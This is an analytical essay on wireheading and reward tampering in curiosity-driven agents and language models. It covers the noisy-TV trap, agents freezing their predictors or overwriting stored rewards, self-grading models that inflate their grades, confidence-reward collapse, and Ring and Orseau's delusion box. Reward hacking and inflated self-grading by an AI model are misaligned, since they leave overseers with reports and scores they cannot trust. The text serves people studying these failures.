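The published phrase closest to the premise is in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, whose abstract describes an agent "decoupling the reward from its intended referent". That agent does so by intervening in how it gets its reward. The premise leaves out this intervention. If it were included, the premise would say that an agent wireheads if it separates the signal from its purpose by acting on the mechanism that measures or delivers the reward. The boat would then not be wireheading, and neither would the television-watcher, unless watching, or pressing a remote control, counts as acting on the mechanism.

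Armstrong's reason for not counting the boat as wireheading doesn't fully apply to the television. The boat's world is small, and the designers built the agent to go round and hit targets. He thinks that collecting points by going in circles would look more like wireheading in a richer game, such as one about building a city, because the score there stands for much more. A curious agent in a large building is closer to the city-building case, because its reward should stand for learning about everything within reach, but it gets that reward from one screen.

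### Six ways to get paid for noise

The six cases below involve the same agent, whose reward is its prediction error, and a designer who wants it to learn its way around a building. Nobody wrote the definitions above with a television in mind, so the verdicts are inferences from their wording.

**A television that happens to be on.** The agent walks up to a screen that somebody else left running. This fits Everitt and colleagues' description of ordinary gaming well, since the reward function assigns an unintended high reward to some states and the agent visits them. It could also be read as tampering, because the agent chooses what its predictor trains on, and the predictor is part of the reward function. The designer tacitly assumed that the predictor would train on things it could learn, and the agent makes that assumption fail by staying at the screen, just as the detour around the user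 did in the grid. But this influence reduces the agent's reward. Training on the sixteen pictures lowers the television's reward from 8 bits a step to 4, so the agent would get more if its watching had no effect on the reward function.

**A television with a remote.** The agent now produces the noise by pressing a button, as in the maze experiments. This changes little under most of the definitions, because the button alters the screen, which is part of the world. Under Africa and Ting's condition, the result depends on whether the picture stays on the screen. An ordinary television keeps its picture until the next press, so a model of the environment has to include the channel in the state, and pressing the button is then a task-focused action. If the screen instead flashed one random picture at each press and went dark, a modeller could leave the picture out of the state and treat it as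 a random observation caused by the press. The press would then not be task-focused.

The closest experimental comparison is in Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026). His agents have simulated needs and get reward for relieving them, and one of their actions resets the needs. He classes this action as tampering with the reward function's input, because it changes the level of need that the function receives, even though the designer made the action available. He describes the noisy TV as the agent-controlled source of intrinsic reward closest to the reset action, but he does not call it wireheading. He uses "farming" for repeating a rewarding cycle in the world, such as dropping a key and picking it up again. Pressing a remote for new pictures seems to fit farming better than resetting a need does.

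**A noise machine that the agent builds.** The building has no television, so the agent wires up a box of flickering lights and sits down in front of it. It has altered the world purely to obtain reward, like a cleaning robot that tips over the bin so that it can pick up the rubbish, which most people would call gaming. But the box also resembles Armstrong's domes. A barometer inside a dome correctly measures the air around it, and Armstrong still counts the dome as clear wireheading. The box could therefore be wireheading even though the predictor really is wrong about the lights. If the agent instead covered every wall of the building in flickering lights, the channel would no longer be narrow. That would be worse for the designer but, on Armstrong's definition, less like wireheading.

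**Scrambling its own camera.** The agent loosens a cable so that the camera sends static. The predictor may receive the same images as it would from a television that fills the view, and the agent may earn the same reward, so no test on the images or the reward could tell the two situations apart. Yet all the definitions count this case as tampering or wireheading. Here the noise enters at the camera itself, so it corrupts any reward that relies on the camera, including one for clean floors, while a television traps only an agent whose reward rises with unpredictability.

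Everitt and colleagues note that when the agent and the reward function share a camera, this sort of tampering deprives the agent of information it may need. That is a weak deterrent for a curious agent, because an agent with a steady supply of static no longer needs to see where it is going.

**Stopping its predictor from training.** Suppose the agent can halt its predictor's updates before the predictor has learned a room. In the sixteen-channel example, every look at that room is then worth 8 bits, not just the first. At a discount factor of 0.99, the return is 800 bits, twice that of the television, and the agent needs no noise. This closely fits the clause about conditions, because the designer relied on the predictor's training to lower the reward for familiar places and the agent made that fail. A designer may also have reasons to freeze a predictor, and then no condition fails. In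 Majha and colleagues' graph, halting the updates is an attack on the rule that updates the agent's beliefs. Africa and Ting's description of wireheading as interfering with how rewards are "computed or observed" covers this case, but their formula treats the reward as a fixed function of the observation, so it can't represent a predictor that changes.

**Overwriting the stored reward.** The agent writes a large number into the memory that holds its reward. All the definitions cover this, including the one limited to the reward signal itself. Majha and colleagues simulated something close to this in a grid world where a blue tile replaced the agent's reward signal with the largest whole number the program could handle safely, about $10^{16}$. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile, while agents with less computing power sometimes did not.

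Africa and Ting tested a milder version on language models by using each model's grade for its own work as its reward. On a summarising task, the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1 raised its reward to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the grade came from outside. The model didn't need access to its memory to do this, because the designers had let it set its own reward.

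| Case | Everitt and colleagues | Everitt and Hutter | Majha and colleagues | Armstrong | Africa and Ting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television already on | gaming | no | no | probably not | no |
| Television with a remote | gaming | no | no | unclear | no, if the channel is part of the state |
| Noise machine built by the agent | gaming, or input tampering | no | no | probably | no |
| Camera scrambled | input tampering | yes | yes | yes | yes |
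| Predictor's training stopped | function tampering | yes | yes | yes | in words, not in the formula |
| Stored reward overwritten | function tampering | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Except in the column for Everitt and colleagues, the entries answer the question of whether the agent wireheads.

Everitt and Hutter's entries depend on what counts as the inner reward. Everitt and Hutter describe a principal who judges the state correctly, but a curiosity reward comes from a program, with no principal. The table takes the inner reward to be what that program would compute with its camera, predictor and memory intact. An agent in front of a television really gets that reward, so it is not deluded. If the inner reward is instead the state's true worth to the designer, then a state in which the agent learns nothing is worth nothing, and the 4 bits a step are a delusion in all three cases marked "no".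 But the boat circling its lagoon would then be deluded too, for the same reason. This reading also conflicts with Everitt and Hutter's assumption that delusion arises only when the agent deliberately seeks it, since an agent can wander into a room where a television is on.

### Why the definitions part ways in the middle

The definitions agree that tampering has started by the case of the loosened cable. They differ on the earlier cases because they depend on separating the world from the measurement of it, and prediction error is hard to classify. If prediction error is the reward function, which receives images and returns a number, then the images of the television are accurate and the flaw is in the function that rewards them, so the agent is gaming the reward. If prediction error is instead a gauge of how much the agent has left to learn, then noise makes the gauge misread, much as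 a photograph of a diamond makes a function that counts diamonds miscount. On that reading, an agent that sets up its own noise source is tampering with the input.

On the gauge reading, even the television that was already on is an awkward case. Suppose somebody has hung up a poster of diamonds, and an agent whose reward counts the diamonds in view goes and stands in front of it. The agent has only turned its head, which is normally allowed, but it is hard to believe that the designer's intended range includes staying there forever.

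The other definitions have the same difficulty. Majha and colleagues loosely define the observation as the part of the world that directly affects the agent's sensors, and concede that where to draw its boundary with the state is a difficult modelling choice. If the light from the screen counts as part of the observation, an agent that uses a remote is acting on the observation and is therefore wireheading. Africa and Ting's formula has the opposite problem. A loose cable is a fact about the world, so a modeller can include the camera's condition in the state, and scrambling the camera then counts as a task-focused action. As with the weights in the grid, the label has to come from outside the model.

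As Armstrong argues, the classification depends on the designer's goal throughout. If a technician built the same curious agent to find faulty screens in a warehouse, it would do its job by stopping in front of static, and the remote would only be a nuisance.

### How much the missing action matters

One argument that the agent watching the television is not wireheading is that it did not touch the predictor, the camera or the stored reward. It walked through the building using the movements the designer gave it and watched the screen through a working camera. If somebody unplugs the television, the reward there falls as soon as the predictor has learned the blank screen, and the agent has a reason to explore again. An agent that has overwritten its stored reward has no such reason, whatever happens in the building. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* makes a related distinction between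 "caring about the real world in the wrong way" and not caring about it. The curious agent falls in the first group because it cares about the television.

If tampering means altering equipment, the original wirehead didn't tamper either, since the rat only pressed a lever that others had built. The delusion box in Hibbard's comparison is also ready for use before the agent arrives. Even under the strict definitions, an agent can tamper just by walking the wrong way, as in Everitt and colleagues' detour. So a curiosity agent may be wireheading even if somebody else installed the television, and an agent with a remote, which can bring about its own reward at will, closely resembles the rat.

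That reply shows that an agent can wirehead without building or modifying anything, but not that it can do so without acting on the reward mechanism at all. The current bypassed the rat's eyes, mouth and stomach, whereas the agent sees the television through its camera, as it sees every corridor. The detour in the grid also affected the mechanism, because it kept the wrong weights in place.

An agent watching a television that was already on has taken no tampering action, so gaming is the better name for its behavior. Using the remote is closer to tampering, but the button changes the screen and not the predictor or the camera. The noise machine is the hardest of the six cases to place, because the agent builds a device whose only use is to keep its own reward high. Loosening the cable is tampering, even though the agent may see exactly the same static.

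## A reward computed from the agent's own predictor

The best reason to compare the curious agent with the rat is that the agent's reward is computed from its own predictor, which its behaviour keeps changing. An agent that can change the source of its reward might do so to get more reward. Whether a curious agent can gain from this depends on how the reward is computed from the predictor and how the agent chooses its actions.

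### The weights as reward parameters

A predictor's forecasts depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Writing $\theta_t$ for the weights at step $t$, the reward and the training that follows it are

$$r_t = R(x_t, a_t, x_{t+1};\ \theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, x_t, a_t, x_{t+1})$$

Here $R$ measures how badly the predictor forecast the next observation, and $U$ is one step of training. Both rules stay fixed, and only the weights change.

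Everitt and colleagues model reward function tampering with almost the same pair of rules. The first gives the observed reward as $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state and $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward parameters, such as the two weights in the grid of rocks and diamonds. The second updates the parameters at each step based on their old values, the state, the agent's action, and the parameters $\Theta_*$ that the user intends. The predictor's weights play the role of $\Theta_t$. The agent in the grid can change its parameters on only three squares, but a curious agent changes them wherever it goes, because the predictor trains on whatever the agent has just seen.

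Influencing the reward function therefore can't be enough to count as tampering. Otherwise, a curious agent would be tampering whenever its predictor learned from a walk down a corridor, even though the designer wanted the predictor to learn. The definition avoids this problem because it counts influence as tampering only when the agent breaks a condition that the designer relied on.

Those conditions are harder to state for curiosity than for diamonds. The user of the grid hopes that the parameters will end up at $\Theta_*$. For a curious agent, a perfect predictor would be a poor choice of $\Theta_*$, even though training leads to one. A reward computed with it would be zero for every room in the building and 4 bits a step for the sixteen-channel television, which is close to the opposite of what the designer wants. An ignorant predictor that never changed would also be a poor choice, because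 it would give the agent the same reward for the same room forever. The designer's intention must therefore concern how the weights change, not the values they reach. Reasonable conditions would be that the predictor starts out ignorant, trains on every step the agent takes, and keeps what it has learned. Everitt and colleagues leave agents with intrinsic objectives to future work, so these conditions extend their definition.

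### What freezing the predictor would gain

Suppose the building contains an object that earns the agent 8 the first time it watches, and half as much each time after that. Ignoring discounting, ten steps in front of it earn

$$8 + 4 + 2 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{64} \approx 16$$

If the agent could stop its predictor's training before the first look, every look would earn 8, for a total of 80 over ten steps. If stopping the training took one of those steps, the agent would still earn 72.

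Freezing the predictor raises the reward only by preserving prediction error that training would have removed. An agent caught in a curiosity trap gains nothing from freezing once its predictor has learned the television as well as it can, because the agent receives 4 bits a step either way. Interfering with the predictor therefore gains the agent most where there is a lot left to learn.

Now compare two ways of planning. An agent that adds up the rewards it will actually receive, and foresees what training will do to them, compares 16 with 80 and freezes its predictor. The other way is to score the whole future with the predictor as it is today. If $k$ is the current step, the two agents maximise

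$$\sum_{t \ge k} R(x_t, a_t, x_{t+1};\ \theta_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t \ge k} R(x_t, a_t, x_{t+1};\ \theta_k)$$

The only difference is the subscript on $\theta$. The agent that uses $\theta_k$ expects 80 with or without freezing, since the current predictor gives 8 for every look. It therefore gains nothing by freezing, and it loses reward if freezing uses up a step.

Everitt and colleagues call this principle current-reward-function optimisation. They trace it to Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that defines their reward. Abram Demski makes the same distinction in the forum post *Stable Pointers to Value II*. An agent that predicts its reward and acts to maximise it has an incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward. The incentive disappears if the agent judges its plans with its current utility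 function, because it is no longer trying to predict what that function will output later. Demski calls this the "easy problem of wireheading", in contrast to a harder one where the function itself is an estimate of what humans want and the agent can manipulate the humans.

The agent that plans with today's predictor expects a total reward of 80 but will get 16. At the next step it plans again with a slightly better predictor and may choose a different plan. This matters once the building offers an alternative, such as a television that gives a reward of 3 per step. An agent that does not freeze its predictor watches the object twice, for rewards of 8 and then 4. A third look would give only 2, so it spends the remaining eight steps at the television. The table gives the reward that three kinds of planner expect at the start, assuming that freezing carries no penalty.

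| How the agent plans | Expected without freezing | Expected with freezing | Freezes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the rewards it will receive | 8 + 4 + 24 = 36 | 80 | yes |
| Scores with today's predictor, and foresees that it will later leave the object | 8 + 8 + 24 = 40 | 80 | yes |
| Scores with today's predictor, and assumes it will keep to today's plan | 80 | 80 | no |

The middle agent freezes its predictor even though it scores everything with today's predictor. By that predictor's scores, its later self will make a mistake by walking away from an object worth 8, and freezing the predictor would prevent this. Everitt and colleagues reach a similar result for agents whose reward depends on beliefs formed by a predictive model that is still in training. An agent that allows for changes in its later choices may have a reason to preserve the model, while one that ignores them has none.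 Their result concerns a fixed reward function applied to the agent's beliefs, so it doesn't strictly cover curiosity, but the example works the same way. Scoring with today's predictor removes the incentive to freeze it only if the agent also ignores how its choices will change.

The agent in the last row never tampers with its predictor. After two looks, its updated predictor gives 2 for the object and 3 for the screen, so the agent still goes to the screen and stays there. The remedy for tampering therefore does not fix the curiosity trap. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit in general terms when they say that their designs still leave open the problem of specifying a good reward.

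### Agents that learn without planning

Most curious agents, including those in the maze with the television, don't plan like this. They learn by policy gradient, which makes actions more likely when they are followed by more reward than usual. At each step, such an agent receives $R(\cdot;\theta_t)$, computed with the predictor's current weights. The reward for the same behaviour gradually falls as the predictor learns, but the agent doesn't represent this change or its cause.

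The sum that uses $\theta_t$ describes what this training favours, because it adds up the rewards the agent receives. But the agent does not foresee anything, so it would learn to freeze its predictor only if freezing were an available action and it happened to try it. The run in which it did so would earn 80 instead of 16, and training would make freezing more likely. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, gives the same condition for reinforcement learning in general. Algorithms that learn from a reward at each step have an incentive to tamper, and the agent can act on it if its trained model can predict what tampering would do. The agents in the maze could move and change channels but had no action that could freeze the predictor, so their behaviour is no evidence about whether they would have frozen it.

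Many policy-gradient agents also learn to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. That estimate comes from past rewards, so it lags behind the predictor, and an object that used to give a reward of 8 may still look valuable for some time after the predictor has learned to predict it. This resembles scoring the future with an old predictor, which current-reward-function optimisation does by design, but here it is an error that further training corrects.

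Turning such an agent into one that deliberately uses today's reward function would be difficult. It would need what Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call query access, the ability to evaluate the reward function on situations that have not happened. They built a version without planning for a grid of rocks and diamonds. It had one value estimate for rocks and another for diamonds, and the current reward rule determined which one it used. It collected less reward than a standard agent, which quickly learned to tamper, but gathered diamonds much better. This worked because there were only two reward rules to prepare for. A predictor's weights can take far too many values for a designer to train an estimate for each.

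Query access raises another problem for a curious agent that does plan. To estimate its future reward, the agent has to imagine its next observation, and it would naturally use its own predictor to do so. If the predictor makes a single best guess, the imagined observation equals the forecast, and the agent expects no error anywhere. To work out how surprised it should expect to be, the agent needs a predictor that gives probabilities.

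The forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* questions whether even a planning agent would aim at reward itself. It considers agents that learn from experience which things lead to reward and then plan to bring those things about. These agents learn when their reward forecasts are wrong. Once an agent has found something that predicts the reward well, the errors stop, and later discoveries about where the reward comes from get no credit for it. On this account, an agent that has learned that watching the screen leads to reward would seek the screen. It might later discover that its predictor computes the reward, without gaining any inclination to change that number. The argument draws on a theory of how human brains work, and the post offers no experiment, so it only gives a reason to doubt that a stuck agent must be seeking reward for its own sake.

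### Whether it matters where the reward is computed

The reward comes from inside the agent, but a serious objection to drawing any conclusion from this is that all rewards do. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the textbook picture, where a "critic" in the environment hands the agent its reward. They point out that in an animal, neurons in the brain produce every reward signal, and food is only one trigger. They therefore divide the agent's environment into an external part, the world, and an internal part, the rest of the animal's body and brain, and place all reward signals in the internal part. These signals can still depend on both parts. The reward from food depends on the food and on how full the animal is, and the pleasure monkeys seem to get from working on mechanical puzzles depends on the puzzles as well as the monkeys.

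The same is true of artificial agents. A cleaning robot's reward for a clean floor may come from a program on its own computer, and we wouldn't call the robot wireheaded for that. The rat's reward was also internal when it ate mash, so the reward's location can't be what made the lever special.

Singh and colleagues classify rewards by how directly they relate to fitness, rather than by where they come from. They score each possible reward function by how well an agent that learns from it does on a separate measure of fitness, over its lifetime and across a range of environments. This measure is analogous to an animal's reproductive success. Some rewards, such as those for food, are closely related to fitness, while others, such as those for exploration, help only indirectly. They conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum of directness, with no sharp boundary between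 them. By that standard, a prediction-error reward is only distantly related to the designer's goal and helps only in certain environments, which don't include a building with a noisy television.

The part of the analogy that survives the objection is that a curiosity agent's reward depends partly on what the agent has learned. The forum post about desires and brains distinguishes rewards grounded in the world from reward signals that partly depend on the agent's learning. Prediction error is a mixture, because the next observation comes from the world, the forecast comes from the agent's learning, and the agent's actions decide what it learns from. This dependence isn't unique to curiosity. Designers often train a reward function on human ratings of the agent's own output, and the agent can then influence that function through what it produces, even if the function runs on a computer in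 another country. Everitt and colleagues call inappropriate influence of this kind feedback tampering.

The grounded half limits the curious agent. To receive a large reward, the agent has to reach a situation where the next observation actually differs from the forecast, rather than just declare a surprise.

### A model that sets its own grade

In experiments by Africa and Ting, a language model writes an answer to a task and then grades it. Each action is a pair $(y, g)$, where $y$ is the text of the answer and $g$ is the grade, between 0 and 1. In the condition they call Selfgrade, the reward is $g$ alone, so the model sets its own reward whatever text it writes.

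They prove that an agent that can set its own reward does best to do so. If honest actions yield a reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on any step, and an available action always yields the maximum reward of 1, then choosing that action gains at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ over any honest one, whatever the discount factor. For example, a model whose honest summaries receive at most 0.2 gains at least 0.8 per summary by giving itself the maximum reward.

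The experiment compared three conditions. Under Control, the reward was an outside score. Under Honest, the model also graded itself, but the reward was still the outside score. Under Selfgrade, the model's own grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. For the summaries, "accuracy" measured word overlap with a reference summary, so even decent summaries score well below 1.

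On summarisation, where Llama under Selfgrade learned to collect nearly full reward for poor summaries, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92. The gap was already about 0.55 under Honest, where inflated grades earned the model nothing. So these models overrate their summaries even without that incentive, and basing the reward on the grade added roughly another 0.37. On film reviews the gap under Selfgrade was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that a vague task makes the certain reward of a high grade more attractive early in training. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic and still got 75% of the sums right, so a model can learn a task while also learning to inflate its grades.

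Africa and Ting acknowledge that their experiment, which used two small models and three simple tasks, can't show how larger models would behave. It is still useful as a contrast with the noisy TV. Both rewards come from inside the agent, but the television-watcher's reward depends on what is on the screen, while a self-grading model can give itself full reward for any text, even nonsense, in any situation.

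### Training on confidence

The model's confidence in its own output, a reward that has become popular for language models since 2025, falls between these two. Designers use it because checking answers takes a lot of work and confident answers are more often right. Its sign is the opposite of a curiosity reward's. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) notes that exploration methods mostly maximise entropy, while its own method minimises it.

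One version, self-certainty, looks at the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and measures how far they are from treating all tokens as equally likely:

$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(\text{uniform} \,\|\, p_i)$$

where $n$ is the length of the answer, $p_i$ are the probabilities at position $i$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With just two possible tokens, a 50–50 split scores 0 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.74 bits.

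The early results were good. *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) reported an accuracy gain of 21.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after only 10 or 20 training steps. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as the only reward. It raised the MATH500 accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% the same model reached when trained with the correct answers.

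With longer training, however, accuracy rose and then fell under nearly every setting tried in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared five rewards that a model of 1.7 billion parameters derives from its own outputs, four based on confidence and one on agreement among its answers. The agreement reward kept rising while the accuracy of the answers it favoured declined. Even under the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the training problems. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, which led to very short answers because every extra token lowers the product. Rewards that averaged over tokens led to repetition. The self-certainty and agreement rewards degraded most slowly.

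He and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple calculation for the reward based on agreement. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. In the idealised version, each round of training multiplies the odds of the most common answer by a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is 2 and the most common answer, which is wrong, comes up 40% of the time. After one round it comes up 57% of the time, after two rounds 73%, and after ten more than 99.8%. Real training moves more slowly in the same direction. The correct answer never enters the calculation, so training reinforces whichever answer the model already gave most often. When they trained a model on 25 single problems with a confidence reward, only 3 answers changed between right and wrong, and the model became more confident in the other 22. Training on six problems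 where the favoured answers were mostly wrong still turned two other problems from wrong to right.

Other papers report similar results. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that models trained on such internal signals improve at first, then fall below their starting performance. In *Less Data Approximates More* (2026), the model trained with Intuitor finished with the highest self-certainty and the lowest accuracy of all the settings compared. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that rewarding self-certainty alone led to templates of about 100 tokens, regardless of the question. *DE-Venus* (2026) offers confidence rewards in its training framework but warns that an overconfident model may reinforce its own errors.

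In a curious agent, the predictor's learning pushes the reward down. Confidence training has no such opposing effect, because the network that produces the answers also scores them. Each update that makes the model surer of its answers raises the reward for giving them again. This is closer to the closed loop that people fear in the noisy TV, although the model never modifies its reward function in any sense a programmer would recognise.

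*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* also compares a run scored by a frozen copy of the original model with a run scored by the model as it changed during training. Around the hundredth step, the model with the frozen scorer learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer, which raised its certainty score. Its answers suddenly grew longer and its accuracy collapsed. The run with the updated scorer stayed stable. A frozen scorer keeps rewarding this trick, just as a frozen predictor keeps rewarding a familiar object, and continued updating removes the reward in both cases. But the updated scorer was shown to be stable only for the length of the test, and the collapse that He and colleagues reported came at around 1,000 steps.

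The same researchers also tried training the model to raise its certainty score directly, instead of using the score to rank its answers. Accuracy improved for a while, and then the model inflated its own certainty and collapsed. The equivalent for a curious agent would be to train its predictor to make mistakes, whereas the standard design trains it to avoid them.

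## Delusion boxes and agents that seek knowledge

An agent that freezes its predictor or sets its own reward interferes with how the program computes the reward. It could instead leave the computation alone and change the observations that go into it. The delusion box is the extreme case of this input tampering, because it lets the agent write its own observations. A curious agent is rewarded for observations it failed to predict, so it might seem to have no use for a box that shows it only what it chose to see. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), which introduced the box, compares four idealised agents and concludes that three of them would use it constantly, while the one that seeks knowledge would not. However, its argument leaves out randomness, and the observations from a noisy TV are entirely random.

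### A box between the world and the sensor

The four agents are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent. Such an agent starts with a list of every program that might be its environment and a prior probability for each. Each program takes in the agent's actions and puts out observations. When an observation arrives, the agent strikes off every program that would have produced a different one. The total probability of the programs still on the list, written $\rho(h)$ for a history $h$ of actions and observations, can therefore only stay the same or fall. To choose an action, the agent works through the possible futures, weights each by its probability, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could do this in full, but Ring and Orseau want to know what the best possible agent would do.

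The box sits between the agent and what they call the inner environment, which is the rest of the world. At each step the agent's action has two parts,

$$a_t = \langle d_t,\ a^e_t \rangle, \qquad o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action, such as a step forward, and $o^e_t$ is the observation that the inner environment returns. The other part of the agent's action, $d_t$, is a program that the agent writes for the box. The box runs it on the incoming observation, and the agent sees only the output. At the start the program is the identity function, so observations pass through unchanged. The agent could replace it with a program that brightens every picture, or with one that ignores its input and always shows a sunset. The inner environment has no access to the program. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts, and has to discover the box by exploring.

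The agents differ in their utility functions and in how far ahead they look:

- The reward-seeking agent receives a number between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and adds these numbers up over a fixed number of future steps.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations meet a given condition. Each step of delay halves the value.
- The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 for each observation it forecasts correctly and 0 for each one it gets wrong.
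- The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility $-\rho(h)$, judged at a fixed distance in the future. It does best when it has struck as much probability as possible off its list.

Ring and Orseau give a simple example of why a utility function needs careful design. If a designer wants a robot to explore and rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, the robot will soon learn that driving in circles is the best policy.

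### When the reward-seeker uses the box

The reward-seeker can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It starts out unsure whether the box exists, so we need to work out how sure it must be before it tries this. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step it could get without the box.

If it acts as though there is a box, it gets 1 per step when it is right and at least 0 when it is wrong, so this choice is worth at least $p$. If it ignores the box, it gets $\bar r$ in the worlds that contain one. In the worlds without one, Ring and Orseau generously allow it the maximum of 1. Ignoring the box is therefore worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent uses the box once

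$$p > p\bar r + 1 - p, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an average outside reward of one half, the threshold is two thirds. An agent that earns nothing outside needs only a probability of one half, and one that earns 0.9 needs about 0.91. As long as the outside reward is below the maximum, the threshold is below 1, and Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can raise $p$ as high as necessary. Where a value is uncertain, the derivation uses an assumption that favours staying out of the box, so the true threshold could be lower.

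A better job outside therefore delays the agent but does not keep it out. (Ring and Orseau go on to argue that such an agent, if the world could also rewrite its code, would act mainly to survive.)

### The prediction-seeker and the knowledge-seeker

The goal-seeking agent uses the box to fake the observations that count as success. Suppose faking takes one step and works with probability $p$, while actually reaching the goal takes ten steps. If each step of delay halves the value of success, faking is worth $p \cdot 2^{-1}$ and reaching the goal is worth $2^{-10}$, so the agent prefers faking when $p$ exceeds 1 in 512.

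Each wrong prediction lets the prediction-seeker rule out environments that hold at least half of the remaining probability, so it makes about $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors while learning an environment with prior probability $\rho(q)$. Suppose the programs that contain a box have a combined prior of 1 in 8, while the one true program has a prior of 1 in $2^{1000}$. The agent then needs around three errors to become convinced that there is a box, but could need a thousand to learn the world behind it. Once it thinks a box is more likely than not, it programs the box to show something predictable, such as the same picture forever, and makes no more mistakes.

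The knowledge-seeker has the opposite problem. Suppose it knows its building has a box and three closed rooms, each with a lamp that may be on or off. That leaves eight possible programs, each with probability 1/8. When it opens the first door, it rules out half of them and $\rho(h)$ falls from 1 to 1/2. After the third door, $\rho(h)$ is 1/8. If the agent instead programs the box to show a lit lamp, all eight programs predict that it will see one, so seeing it rules out none of them and $\rho(h)$ stays at 1. This illustrates Ring and Orseau's argument that output from the box can at best establish that the box exists, while observing the world outside it can still rule out programs.

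More elaborate programs don't help either. A fixed program can turn four possible pictures from the world into four others, or into fewer, but never into five. Its output is at most as varied as the original observation, so leaving the box alone is never worse.

Based on this comparison, Ring and Orseau suggest that the knowledge-seeker may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence. They write that the other agents are interested "only in some inner value", while the knowledge-seeker is interested in every part of its environment. They also describe a surprise-seeking agent that scores 1 whenever its observation differs from its forecast, and say that it can't satisfy itself with the box. Of their agents, this one is the most like the curious agent in the maze.

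### What the result assumes

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments", and say that they give proofs only where possible. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, remarks that the arguments for the agents that use the box look formal but are not complete proofs. The argument about the knowledge-seeker has another gap, because it covers only an agent that already knows the true environment and plans accordingly. Ring and Orseau say they "expect" a learning agent to behave similarly. They claim only that the knowledge-seeker will not use the box consistently, so it might still try the box occasionally.

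The argument that a surprise-seeker is immune to the delusion box also assumes that the agent can predict the output of the program it chose. The program is part of the agent's action, so an ideal agent takes it into account when forecasting its next observation and can work out what any program will produce. Trained neural networks can't do this for every program, as the pseudo-random number generator showed. If a real curious agent could load such a generator into the box, it would probably fail to predict the output, even though it had chosen the program, and would keep collecting reward.

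The most important assumption is that every environment on the list is a deterministic program, which gives the same observations whenever the agent takes the same actions. This rules out a box that produces true randomness, as Hibbard (2014) explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. His version of the result requires that the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability, and that the agent cannot predict the environment. A truly random box gives the knowledge-seeker an endless run of improbable observations, which is what its utility function rewards. If the agent can predict the environment perfectly, it gains no more from the world than from the box. Hibbard accordingly describes the knowledge-seeker as an agent that maximises the entropy of its observations.

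A television showing static has the same effect without a delusion box. An agent that considers only deterministic programs treats static as information. Only programs with those particular frames somehow built in could have produced a thousand frames of static, so each new frame rules out nearly all the remaining programs. The agent takes this as progress in identifying its world, although the next frame is as unpredictable as ever.

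In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau acknowledged that the agent he and Ring had introduced works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, he said, it may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", which he thought could well be called "self-delusion". In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) had proved that such an agent eventually explores its world optimally for a certain class of ways of weighting the future, but the proof doesn't cover worlds that contain noise.

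### Entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) repairs the earlier definition of a knowledge-seeking agent by allowing for chance. It shows that the new agent does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead into traps it cannot escape.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set the old and new agents side by side. Let each hypothesis $\nu$ about the environment give a probability $\nu(o)$ to the next observation $o$, and let $w_\nu$ be the agent's confidence in that hypothesis. The agent's overall forecast is the weighted mixture

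$$\rho(o) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(o)$$

An observation can be improbable under this mixture because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, or because the true hypothesis itself involves chance. The 2011 agent can't distinguish these cases, since its utility depends only on $\rho$. Aslanides and colleagues call it entropy-seeking and describe two versions. The Square agent has the utility $-\rho(h)$, as in Ring and Orseau's paper, and the Shannon agent has $-\log \rho(h)$, the surprisal of everything it has seen. The Shannon agent is thus similar to an idealised curious agent, since the curious agent's prediction-error reward is a proxy for surprisal.

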